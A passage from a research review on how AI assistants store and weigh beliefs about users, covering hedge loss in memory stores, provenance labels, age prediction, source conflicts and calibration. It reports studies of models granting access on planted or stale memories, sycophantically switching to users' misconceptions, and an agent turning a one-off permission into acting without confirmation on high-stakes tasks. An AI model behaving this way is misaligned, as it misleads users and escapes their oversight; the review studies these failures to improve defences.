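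A developer could expose some of these beliefs by asking the model about the user after each conversation, as Holmov and colleagues did, and storing the answers as inferred beliefs. This would capture only the attributes the developer asked about, and the answers could depend on how the questions were worded. It would also create lasting records of guesses about income or politics that might otherwise disappear when the conversation ends.

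## Does marking a belief as uncertain change what the assistant does?

Storing a confidence with each belief is useful only if it changes what the assistant later does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can store a low-confidence guess and later present it as fact unless the entry includes the confidence. Experiments with memory suggest that including it is often not enough.

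The most direct test is in *Manufactured Confidence*, by the independent researcher Alex Kwon. A model decides whether Alice, an invented employee, may use various company resources. The clearance levels are viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is actually a viewer, but the model's memory lists her as an admin. The model can grant each request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't determine her clearance. Any access it grants above viewer level is a mistake.

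### How hedges disappear

Kwon gave five versions of the same remark to three memory stores. Two of them, Mem0 and LangMem, rewrite conversations as short facts. In one version, a user complains about the coffee machine and adds that "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products turned all five versions into plain facts, with no sign that a user had mentioned the promotion in passing. The third store, which keeps every message word for word, also recorded who wrote the remark.

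None of these five remarks contains a word like "probably", although Kwon calls them hedged. They are casual, and the two products removed the casual tone and the speaker. A smaller test of Zep, with 12 invented people, did use hedges. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a fact for 11 of them but never did this with "probably". When a claim named its speaker, Zep dropped the speaker all 12 times, though it also kept the original message.

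Some systems drop qualifiers by design. *CIG* (2026), which measures how much each remark adds to a group discussion, instructs its extraction model to remove hedges. The extractor in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) records the speaker and the date, but when a speaker calls a novel gripping, it reduces the remark to the fact that the speaker read the novel.

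Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using seven sets of memory-writing instructions and seven recent models. Each test claim came from somewhere other than the user, such as a third-party report about the user's home city. In 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model, at least some of these claims entered memory as unqualified facts. Of the claims that models kept, 85% lost their source under minimal instructions, compared with 47% under instructions adapted from LangMem, which ask for caveats on uncertain or reported information.

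More explicit instructions helped further. When Zhan and colleagues required models to store the claim, the models stored it as an unqualified fact in 56% of cases. Telling them to preserve who said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it cut this to 10%. Kwon tried a similar instruction on hearsay about Alice, and wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%. Users' confident statements stayed confident, so the model could still act on them.

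### A remark that goes out of date

A memory that was accurate when it was saved can also cause mistakes later. Kwon wrote four conversations in which a user mentions Alice's promotion and moves on to other things. Alice later loses the admin role. When the same conversation included that news, Mem0 and LangMem both updated her role, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the news never reached the memory system, both products kept the promotion, and the model wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

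Mem0's entry gave an approximate date for the promotion, so Kwon isn't quite right that the stored fact carries no trace of its age. The model relied on the entry anyway. LangMem's entry used the phrase "last week", which would soon be misleading.

The same thing could happen to a user who says "I'm vegetarian" in March and starts eating meat in the summer. Keeping the user's exact words wouldn't help, because the user had no doubt when they said it.

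### Confidence counts for more than source

To find out what the model was responding to, Kwon bypassed the memory stores and put seven versions of the false claim straight into the prompt. The table shows how many requests each model wrongly granted. Because of the mix of requests, the highest possible figure was 81%.

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
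|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, falsely citing a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

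The clearest comparison is between "a user states" and "a user thinks". Both name the same source, but four of the five models acted on nearly every false claim with the first wording, and none did with the second. Naming the source made a substantial difference only for Haiku.

When Alice was an admin but the memory described her in confident terms as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied every request she was entitled to make, so the models did not simply tend to approve requests.

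"Reportedly" was the weakest hedge. Four models granted as many requests with it as with a plain statement, and Llama granted 68%. In their explanations, GPT-4o mini and Llama treated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". Sonnet usually pointed out that the memory was unverified, then granted the request anyway. GPT-5.4, a newer model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly".

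Hedges worked less well when the models had to approve expenses based on an inflated budget figure. As before, naming a source made no difference. "Probably around" had little or no effect on four of the five models, which may have read it as a sign of rounding. Only a statement that nobody had reconciled the figure worked on all five.

These results come from one author and a small set of invented scenarios, so they don't show how often real assistants make such mistakes. Three of the five main models were already old by 2026. Most of the detailed tests also involved access control, where one memory settles the decision, whereas a restaurant suggestion can draw on several things the assistant knows about the user.

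### Hedges, tags and warnings

Kwon also kept the claim as a plain statement and added either a passive tag noting that nobody had verified the memory or an instruction to distrust the memory and escalate any decision that depended on it. The table gives the results for access control.

| Addition to the memory | Wrong grants when the memory was false | Needless escalations when it was right |
|---|---|---|
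| None | 77% | 0% |
| "Unverified" tag | 18% to 77%, depending on the model | 0% to 74% |
| Instruction to distrust it | 0% | 100% |

The results for the tag seem to conflict with the earlier table, where "recorded but never verified" stopped almost every wrong grant. The budget tests were similarly mixed. In one experiment, a note that nobody had reconciled the figure cut GPT-4o mini's wrong approvals to zero. In another, the note was in brackets after a plain figure, and wrong approvals stayed at 66%.

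Kwon's explanation is that a model can separate a tag from the claim and ignore the tag, whereas a hedge changes the claim itself. This is plausible, but the experiments varied the wording and the scenarios as well as the position, so any of these could account for some of the gap.

The effect of the instruction to distrust the memory has a simpler explanation. The instruction told the models to escalate, and they did so whether the memory was right or wrong because they had no way to tell which it was.

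A second source solved this for the three models that could also consult a staff directory. They decided every request correctly and escalated none. The task was easy because the directory was always right and the prompt described it as authoritative. An assistant rarely has such a source for facts like a user's diet, but it can ask the user before making a choice that depends on a guess.

None of these measures reliably protects against false memories that someone plants deliberately, because that person can make them sound certain.

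### Labels that come with a rule

Zhan and colleagues help explain why tags work so unevenly. They gave models a memory and a task that needed a detail from it, such as the user's home city. In half the cases, the user had stated the detail, so the model should use it. In the other half, the detail came from a source the model shouldn't rely on without checking with the user. The table gives averages across seven models.

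| What the model saw | Used the detail when it shouldn't | Used it when it should |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50% | 49% |
| The claim with its source in words | 41% | 54% |
| The bare claim and a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26% | 26% |
| The bare claim, a source label and a rule | 6% | 54% |
| The claim with its source in words, a label and a rule | 3% | 54% |

Stating the source in words helped a little. The general warning made models less likely to act on any memory, whether or not they should have. A label with a rule was far more selective. Under the rule, for example, a memory labelled "Unendorsed" could not supply a detail for a protected action without the user's confirmation. Kwon's tag only described the memory and left the model to decide what to do about it.

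Zhan and colleagues never tested the labels without the rule, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed on their own. A rule in a prompt also doesn't prevent all misuse. GPT-5.4 mini still misused 13% of the details when it had the source in words, the label and the rule.

The researchers then built a system that assigned the labels automatically. A model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a program chose the label based on who wrote that message. Wrong actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while correct actions went from 139 to 140.

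Like Zep's tags, these labels would probably not mark "the user is vegetarian" as an inference, because the user wrote both recipe requests. An assistant needs a separate label for its own inferences, even those based on the user's words.

### A rule that the model can't ignore

A program can also enforce the rule. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a system in which code decides how firmly to state an answer. The code records whether the answer came from the model's training, a retrieved document, an inference or something the user said. It combines this with a confidence figure and looks up the wording, such as a light or strong hedge, in a fixed table.

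| Source | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Decline | Strong hedge | Assert |
| Retrieved document | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
| Inference | Decline | Strong hedge | Light hedge |
| Told by the user | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |
| Comparison version that ignores the source | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Assert |

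If the system inferred with a confidence of 0.6 that the user is vegetarian, it would hedge strongly. Even at 0.95, it would not state the inference as a fact. PreCoMem, by contrast, never passes its weights to the model that writes the reply.

Cochinescu tested the system with a very small language model in 120 invented conversations about 60 countries' capitals and continents. The rate of confidently stated falsehoods was 8.7% when the system asserted everything, 3.1% when its wording depended only on confidence, and 1.8% when it also depended on the source. Confidence alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Before the test, Cochinescu had set two percentage points as the smallest gain from using the source that would count, and the actual gain was 1.2.

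The caution also led the full system to answer fewer questions, 83% compared with 93% for the version that asserted everything. It also hedged many correct answers. Of the answers with a light hedge, 97% were right. Most of these were inferences from a capital city to its continent, which are much safer than inferences from a recipe to a diet.

The table would need changes before an assistant could use it for beliefs about its user. It treats what users say with caution, which makes sense for facts like the names of capital cities but not for users' own diets. The system also introduces such claims with "I believe" and doesn't mention that the user supplied them. Most importantly, it controls only the wording of an answer, so an assistant could say "you may be vegetarian" and still leave every steakhouse off a list of restaurants.

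### Keeping enough of the conversation

A label can't replace context that the memory system has discarded. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied how losing this context affects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of being right. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a related question. They counted how often the model switched from a correct answer, given without any context, to the answer that fitted the misconception.

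On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 6% of the time when it saw the whole conversation and 41% of the time when it saw Mem0's memories of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 2% to 40%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from about 1% to between 3% and 4%, depending on the memory system.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to extraction, which tended to keep the user's opinion and lose the assistant's objections. The resulting entry could still accurately record the user's stated belief. The mistake was to treat that belief as evidence that the opinion was correct. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for the same problem by checking whether assistants ignore a memory or limit its use when they should.

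The researchers tried three changes to Mem0, which had a switching rate of 41% on the moral questions in this comparison:

- A warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate to 27%. It also slightly reduced accuracy on a separate test of factual recall.
- Including the assistant's messages in extraction reduced it to 20%.
- Replacing the extracted facts with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced it to 13%, although the summary was about as short as ordinary memories.

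To make Mem0 include the assistant's messages, Bensal and colleagues relabelled them as the user's. Mem0 then typically recorded the misconception and the correction as two conflicting opinions held by the user. The answers improved even though the correction was attributed to the wrong speaker, which suggests that the improvement came mainly from showing the model the correction. But the relabelling also made the model of the user less accurate, so the researchers recommend keeping both views and attributing each to the right speaker.

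An assistant can apply a user's request too broadly even when it keeps the original conversation. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told an AI agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent later faced high-stakes everyday tasks where it should have checked with the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking in less than 1% of runs with no memory, 34% with a transcript of the earlier chore and 79% with a note it had written itself. The notes usually turned a request about one chore into a standing rule. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, did much better, with rates of 1%, 3% and 5%.

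For the vegetarian example, these results support an entry such as "Asked for vegetarian lasagne and curry recipes in March; may be vegetarian", labelled "inferred" and paired with a rule. Under such a rule, the assistant could use an inferred diet to add options to a list, but not to remove any until the user confirms the diet. In April, it would include some good vegetarian restaurants among its suggestions, or ask whether the user eats meat.

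Code could enforce this rule when the assistant books a table, because the booking has to pass through a program that can check where each detail came from. The rule is harder to enforce when the assistant just replies, because a program can't easily tell whether a belief about the user's diet has shortened the list. For ordinary replies, the rule would have to go in the prompt, which was enough for most of the models Zhan and colleagues tested.

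## Which source should win when sources disagree?

An assistant that waits for the user to confirm an inferred diet treats the user's word as final. A fixed ranking applies the same idea to every conflict by putting what the user stated first, what the user did second, and what the assistant inferred last. This is easy to build, for example as one of um's resolvers. PreCoMem has a mild version, in which an inference starts with a lower weight than something the user said or did.

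Users normally know far more about themselves than an assistant that has seen a few of their conversations. Some matters are also theirs to decide, so nothing in their history could show that a user who says "call me Sam" or "no meat, please" is mistaken. Corrections also need to take effect, and European law gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. If recipe requests could override the statement "I'm not vegetarian", a user who often cooks for a vegetarian sister would have to keep repeating it.

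### When a statement should not win

Some statements, such as lines typed during a role-playing game, were never meant to describe the user. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory in AI agents, instructs the model that extracts memories to treat explicit statements such as "I usually..." as strong candidates, even if the user says them only once. It also instructs the model not to record obvious jokes, sarcasm or metaphors as facts, so "my boss is a vampire" should not lead to an entry about the boss. These instructions don't help much with "I'm basically vegetarian now", said half in jest, because the model still has to guess how serious the user was.

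Sincere statements go out of date. Under a strict ranking, where a statement outranks any number of observations, "I'm vegetarian" from March would still override six months of chicken recipes.

Other statements and choices concern somebody else. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that a gift for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. Their system records each belief with its evidence, its status and its scope, meaning the situations in which it applies. In one example, it ties a vegetarian preference to the user's partner and leaves it out when the user orders dinner. Recording scope removes some apparent conflicts, since "cooks vegetarian food for a sister" is compatible with eating steak on Friday. HabitusMem did better than other memory systems on two benchmarks, though Lu and colleagues attribute its better answers mainly to training it to pick the beliefs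 relevant to each request.

Observations can also be about the wrong person. On a shared account, the sister might have typed the request for lasagne herself.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Situated Identity Test*, put the difference between a claim and its truth into a formula. Their paper is about AI characters with invented life histories, whom users may try to talk into false memories. When a user *u* asserts a proposition *χ* at time *t*, the system records only that the assertion took place:

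AssertedBy(*u*, *χ*, *t*) ⇏ *χ*

The crossed arrow means "does not entail". If a user insists that a character grew up in Paris, the character can remember the claim without believing it. The claim becomes a belief only if a predefined rule allows that kind of source. He and Yu distinguish six kinds of source, including user reports, trusted records and unsupported assertions.

An assistant could store "I'm vegetarian" in the same way, as something the user asserted on a certain date. The difficult part is deciding when an assertion is good enough, which the formula leaves to the rule. The rule could let the assistant accept the user's word on diet immediately but require more evidence that the user is over 18.

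### Preferences, habits and facts

How much a user's word should count depends on what the belief is about.

| Type of belief | Example | Weight of the user's word | What could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Prefers vegetarian food | Strong | Usually only a newer statement |
| Ability or habit | Exercises four times a week | Moderate | Test results or activity logs |
| Checkable fact | Is over 18 | Weak, if something depends on it | An official document |

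Someone may ask for documentaries and then watch quiz shows every night. The viewing does not necessarily show their real preference, because the request may describe how they would like to spend their evenings. An assistant that quietly recommends more quiz shows has decided for them which preference matters. It could mention the mismatch instead.

People can honestly misreport their own habits. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) cites survey research in which people overstate desirable behaviour, such as exercise and healthy eating, and understate overtime and social isolation.

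Most checkable facts, such as a user's home town, cause little trouble because few users have a reason to lie to an assistant about them. Age is different because teenagers can gain access to restricted things by claiming to be adults.

### When ChatGPT doubts a stated age

ChatGPT does not treat a stated adult age as final. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company's system can move an account into ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra protections, even if the user gave an adult date of birth at signup. The system may look at the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal.

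Under the rule in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a user gets the teen version if they are estimated to be under 18 or say they are 13 to 17. The rule is therefore stricter about claims to be an adult than about claims to be a teenager. This makes sense if wrongly giving a child the adult version does more harm than wrongly restricting an adult.

OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classed about 12% of underage users as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week would be classed as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

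ChatGPT also mistakes some adults for teens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who resent having to hand over more personal details to get out. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so misjudging even 1% of the adults (an invented figure) would put about 9 million people in the wrong version.

Adults can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an official ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Verification isn't available to every account, but OpenAI promises it to adults who lose access to the adult version after an updated prediction. Once a user is verified, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the check takes precedence over both the prediction and the age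 the user gave.

Teenagers who wrongly receive the adult version can also start the same verification process by selecting "I'm under 18", according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A parent can't complete the process for them.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found a gap in this system. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but none switched to the teen version, even when testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Test accounts may not behave enough like a real teenager's for the prediction to work, but ChatGPT doesn't need to predict an age that the user has stated. The testers had stated both ages, so a ranking of sources could not choose between them. The newer age should have won, particularly as it was also the more cautious choice.

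### Five accounts of the same month

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky tested whether software can learn which source to trust. Real personal data with known answers is hard to obtain, so in May 2026 they released a benchmark with 480 invented people. A simulation produced 30 days of each person's life and five descriptions of those days, each with its own faults.

| Source | Built-in fault |
|---|---|
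| Long-term profile | May be out of date |
| Planner | Optimistic |
| Daily self-report | Overstates sleep and exercise, understates working hours |
| Objective log, such as payments and timesheets | Noisy or incomplete |
| Device log, such as a fitness tracker | Missing days and measurements |

There were 18 questions about each person. One asked on how many of the past 30 nights the person had slept at least seven hours, with the options "fewer than 10", "10 to 19" and "20 or more". Methods could choose an answer or skip the question, but the table shows the results when they had to answer every question.

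| Method | How it chooses an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained combination | Learns how each source tends to err on each question | 80.3% |
| Best single source | Uses the source that did best on that question in training | 77.3% |
| Best language model | Reads all five sources and a description of their biases | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | Takes the most common answer | About 69% |

Majority voting did worse than relying on one well-chosen source because biased sources can outvote an accurate one. If the planner and the self-report both indicate 20 good nights and the tracker correctly indicates 15, majority voting picks 20.

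The trained method counts how often each source gives each answer, using people whose true answers are known. It can then work out which true answer best explains a new set of reports. It also estimates whether a person's habits have changed recently or differ from what they say. Describing the biases to language models in words improved their accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 scored only 71.4% even when it received the same extracted answers as the trained method, so reading the sources wasn't the main difficulty.

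The language models rarely skipped questions. GPT-5.4 skipped roughly 5% to 8% of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 skipped none. In the best language model result with skipping, the model answered 95.4% of questions and got 71.0% of those right. The trained method answered 78.3% and got 85.3% of those right. By skipping the rest, it gave up about 14 right answers and avoided about 8 wrong ones per 100 questions.

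The trained method learned from the true answers of people in the same simulation, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Real users' biases may differ from one another's and from those the researchers built in. The benchmark's questions are also mainly about what people did, so the results support weighing sources by topic for habits but don't show which source should win on preferences.

### Four policies for one diet

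Suppose the user in the running example eats meat. In June they say "I'm not vegetarian", and in July they ask for another vegetarian recipe for their sister. The following year they give up meat without saying so and start asking only for vegetarian restaurants. The table shows what an assistant would believe about their diet under each policy.

| Event | Fixed ranking | Newest wins | Weighing by topic | Asking the user |
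|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: asks for a restaurant | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Unsure | Not vegetarian, after one question |
| May: mentions the sister | Vegetarian | Vegetarian | Unknown | Not vegetarian |
| July: asks for another recipe | Not vegetarian | Vegetarian | Not vegetarian | Not vegetarian |
| Next year: gives up meat | Not vegetarian | Vegetarian | Increasingly unsure | Out of date until it asks again |

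A fixed ranking of sources protects the June correction but prevents the assistant from noticing a real change. Letting the newest evidence win allows the assistant to notice the change but leaves the correction unprotected. Neither policy helps in May, because the remark about the sister doesn't contradict the inferred diet.

Of the methods that don't ask the user, weighing sources by topic works best, though somebody has to choose the weights. For diet, recipe requests count as weak evidence, the user's statements as strong evidence, and a long run of restaurant choices as something in between.

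Some conflicts can't be resolved by any weighting of the sources. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such cases for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, including 227 in which sources contradict each other. In one, a user asks what documents to gather for an insurance claim, and the memory store contains a written policy and an unverified spoken exception to it. A sensible assistant would tell the user to keep all the evidence or get the exception confirmed in writing. The other options in the study include giving an answer that depends on the circumstances, asking for clarification and suggesting a reversible trial. The five models tested were better at noticing conflicts than at asking a question that would settle them.

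### When a question is worth asking

Lu and colleagues judge a memory by its expected loss, which weights the cost of each possible mistake by its probability. The same calculation can show when to ask. Suppose that booking a steakhouse for a vegetarian costs 8 points, booking a vegetarian restaurant for someone who wanted meat costs 3, and asking a question costs 1. (These costs are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the user is vegetarian, the assistant should ask when

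1 < min(8*p*, 3(1 − *p*)).

With the probabilities from the earlier Bayesian example, the expected costs are:

| | *p* | Book the steakhouse | Book the vegetarian restaurant | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remark about the sister | 0.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | **1** |
| After the remark | 0.1 | **0.8** | 2.7 | 1 |

The assistant should therefore ask in April but not after the remark in May. If an allergy is dangerous, it should ask even when the chance of a mistake is small. If a mistake loses 1,000 points, a 1% chance of making it is an expected loss of 10 points.

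The assistant can often lose fewer points by compromising than by asking. If it books a restaurant with good food of both kinds, it might lose only 0.5 points, whatever the user eats. But that loss recurs with every booking and reaches 1.5 points by the third, so it would have been better to ask once at the start and remember the answer.

The calculation assumes that the user's answer is reliable, which is reasonable for diet. Asking about sleep would produce another self-report with the usual bias, and a 15-year-old who has claimed to be 25 would probably repeat the claim if asked. This is why OpenAI's appeal requires a selfie or an ID.

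A question can also reveal what the assistant suspects. Few people would mind "Do you eat meat?", but "Are you pregnant?" could be upsetting, particularly if someone else can see the screen. The assistant could instead ask whether there is anything the user would rather not eat or drink, which is all it needs to know to book a table.

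## What should a confidence figure mean, and can it be made accurate?

In April, the assistant decided to ask the user about their diet because it put the probability that they were vegetarian at 0.6. If the right figure was 0.9, it should have booked the vegetarian restaurant without asking. Developers therefore need to check whether an assistant's confidence figures match how often its beliefs are true.

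### Measuring confidence

A system is calibrated if 60% of the beliefs it holds with a confidence of 0.6 are true, and likewise for every other figure. A single belief can't show this, because a user either is vegetarian or isn't. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes three common measures. Here *pᵢ* is the confidence in belief *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, and *n* is the number of beliefs.

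- **Calibration gap:** (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*). This is the average confidence minus the share of beliefs that are true, so a positive gap means overconfidence.
- **Expected calibration error (ECE):** Σ (*n_b*/*n*) |*p̄_b* − *ȳ_b*|. This groups beliefs with similar confidence into bins, takes the size of the gap in each bin *b*, and averages these with larger bins counting for more.
- **Brier score:** (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)². This is the average squared error, so lower is better.

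Another measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates true beliefs from false ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true belief has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three assistants each hold the same ten beliefs about a user, of which six are true:

| Assistant | Confidence in the six true beliefs | Confidence in the four false beliefs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
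|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 for four, 0.4 for two | 0.8 for one, 0.4 for three | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.9 for all | 0.8 for all | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help anyone decide which beliefs to act on. Assistant C has the worst calibration but the best separation. A developer who learned which beliefs were true could fix C's figures by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0, but no such replacement would help A.

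Recommender systems use this kind of correction. They score items to sort them, but Kweon (2024) points out in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* that these scores aren't probabilities. One user might have a 30% chance of liking the third item on their list, while another has a 90% chance. Kweon fits functions that turn the scores into probabilities without changing the order of the items.

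Language models can also be better at separation than at calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. It tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it later resolved, but its estimates averaged 62% and it resolved 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received for estimating 10% every time.

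### Three requests, one dinner

Even a well-calibrated model can reach the wrong figure if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of users are vegetarian, which is odds of 1 to 9, and vegetarians are six times as likely as other users to ask for a vegetarian recipe. (Both figures are invented.) That six is the likelihood ratio of a request, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it each time:

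| Vegetarian recipe requests | Odds | Probability that the user is vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| 2 | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| 3 | 216 to 9 | 96% |

This multiplication assumes that the requests are independent, apart from their connection to the user's diet. But the user might be planning one dinner and ask for a starter, a main course and a dessert. The first request still raises the probability to 40%. The user would then probably make the other two requests whoever the dinner was for, so they add almost no evidence. An assistant that treats all three as independent will be 96% confident when the evidence supports only about 40%.

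*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates the mistake with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker than two independent reports.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much weight to give the evidence in such in-between cases. They consider three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is 0 if the reports' errors are unrelated and 1 if the reports are always right or wrong together. The last column of the table applies their weights to the recipe requests. This is only a rough guide, because a request with a likelihood ratio of 6 is stronger evidence than one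 of their reports.

| Dependence | What three reports are worth | Probability that the user is vegetarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 96% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |

The assistant needs provenance to determine which row applies. It has to record each request separately, with enough context to show whether the requests were for the same dinner. The label "from the user" is not enough, because it applies to all three requests in either case. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models need information about how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as well as their source labels and stated confidence.

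A simple safeguard is to count each source once. *CauProphet* (2026), for example, lets each episode an agent has experienced contribute only one claim about a given cause and effect. Shao and colleagues tested this kind of instruction on four models. When a source's reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and became less accurate because they ignored good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with independent reports, but better when the reports were fully dependent. An assistant should therefore count each dinner once, rather than each user once, and will sometimes have to guess which requests belong to the same dinner.

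### Lowering the figure again

In the running example, the user explains in May that they were cooking for their sister. Someone cooking for a vegetarian sister is about equally likely to ask for these recipes whatever they eat themselves, so each request now has a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 6. Dividing the odds of 216 to 9 by 6 three times gives 1 to 9, which is the original 10%. If only two of the three requests were for the sister, the assistant should divide by 6 twice, which gives 40%.

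The assistant can do this only if it has kept the requests or their likelihood ratios. If it stored only "vegetarian, 96%", it can't tell how much of that figure came from the requests.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores several rival explanations, each with its own confidence figure. Supporting evidence of strength Δ raises a figure *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. Three requests of strength 0.4 would take "the user is vegetarian" from 0.4 to 0.64 and then 0.78, even if all three were for one dinner. But when evidence supports a rival, the figure drops to 0.25. If the assistant had stored "the user is cooking for a vegetarian" as a rival, the remark about the sister would therefore lower its confidence that the user is vegetarian. None of the memory systems compared earlier seemed likely to do this. The drop is always to 0.25, however strong the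 other evidence is. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not true probabilities over competing explanations.

Bayesian updating also needs to know how reliable each source is. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, compared it with simply keeping the newest value. On three long conversations from a standard memory test, the simpler method did about as well. Singh then simulated conflicting statements of varying reliability:

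| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Bayesian updating, all statements treated as equally reliable | 67% |
| Keeping the newest value | About 74% |
| Bayesian updating, with the true reliability of each statement | 100% |

Real assistants don't know the true reliability, so Singh also had a model estimate it from wording such as "maybe" or "definitely". This worked perfectly in invented scenarios where confident statements tended to be true, and failed every time in those where confident statements were false.

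### Checking the figures with real people

Shaikh and colleagues tested their General User Models, which generate propositions about a person from their computer activity. Eighteen participants each supplied their last 200 emails and marked 30 propositions about themselves as accurate or not. Ten of the propositions came from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. Shaikh and colleagues selected propositions from across the range of confidence levels.

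| Version | Accurate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the current email | 74% | No confidence figures |
| Also revises recent propositions | 73% | 0.36 |
| Full system, which also searches for older related propositions | 76% | 0.17 |

The search hardly changed the accuracy, but it halved the Brier score. This suggests that seeing related evidence helps a model judge how sure to be. Participants rated all the highest-confidence propositions as accurate, although such a small sample can't have included many of them.

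The researchers then ran the system on five people's computers for five days, using screenshots. Participants rated 79% of propositions as accurate, and the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both studies, but its confidence figures scored slightly better than a constant figure in the first study and much worse in the second. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76 in the first study would have scored 0.18, and giving every one 0.79 in the second would have scored 0.17. The system's figures may still have separated true propositions from false ones, as assistant C's did.

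Most of the error came from underconfidence, which may be due to the prompt. The prompt instructs the model to give a conservative "support score" from 1 to 10 for the amount of evidence behind a proposition, and the system then treats that score as a probability. But a belief can be very likely to be true even with little direct evidence. For example, an inbox may contain no evidence that its owner has a phone, though almost everyone who uses email has one.

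Revision can have the opposite effect. In one example from the paper, the system holds two propositions, each with a score of 6: that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and that they sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a score of 10. The new claim goes further than either original, so it should be less certain than a cautious summary of the two.

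The system could also misjudge its sources. One participant found a fairly confident proposition about their interests that came from a phishing email.

### Are people too generous?

The accuracy figures assume that participants can judge statements about themselves. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch. The students believed that each sketch had been written for them personally, and most rated it as a good description of themselves.

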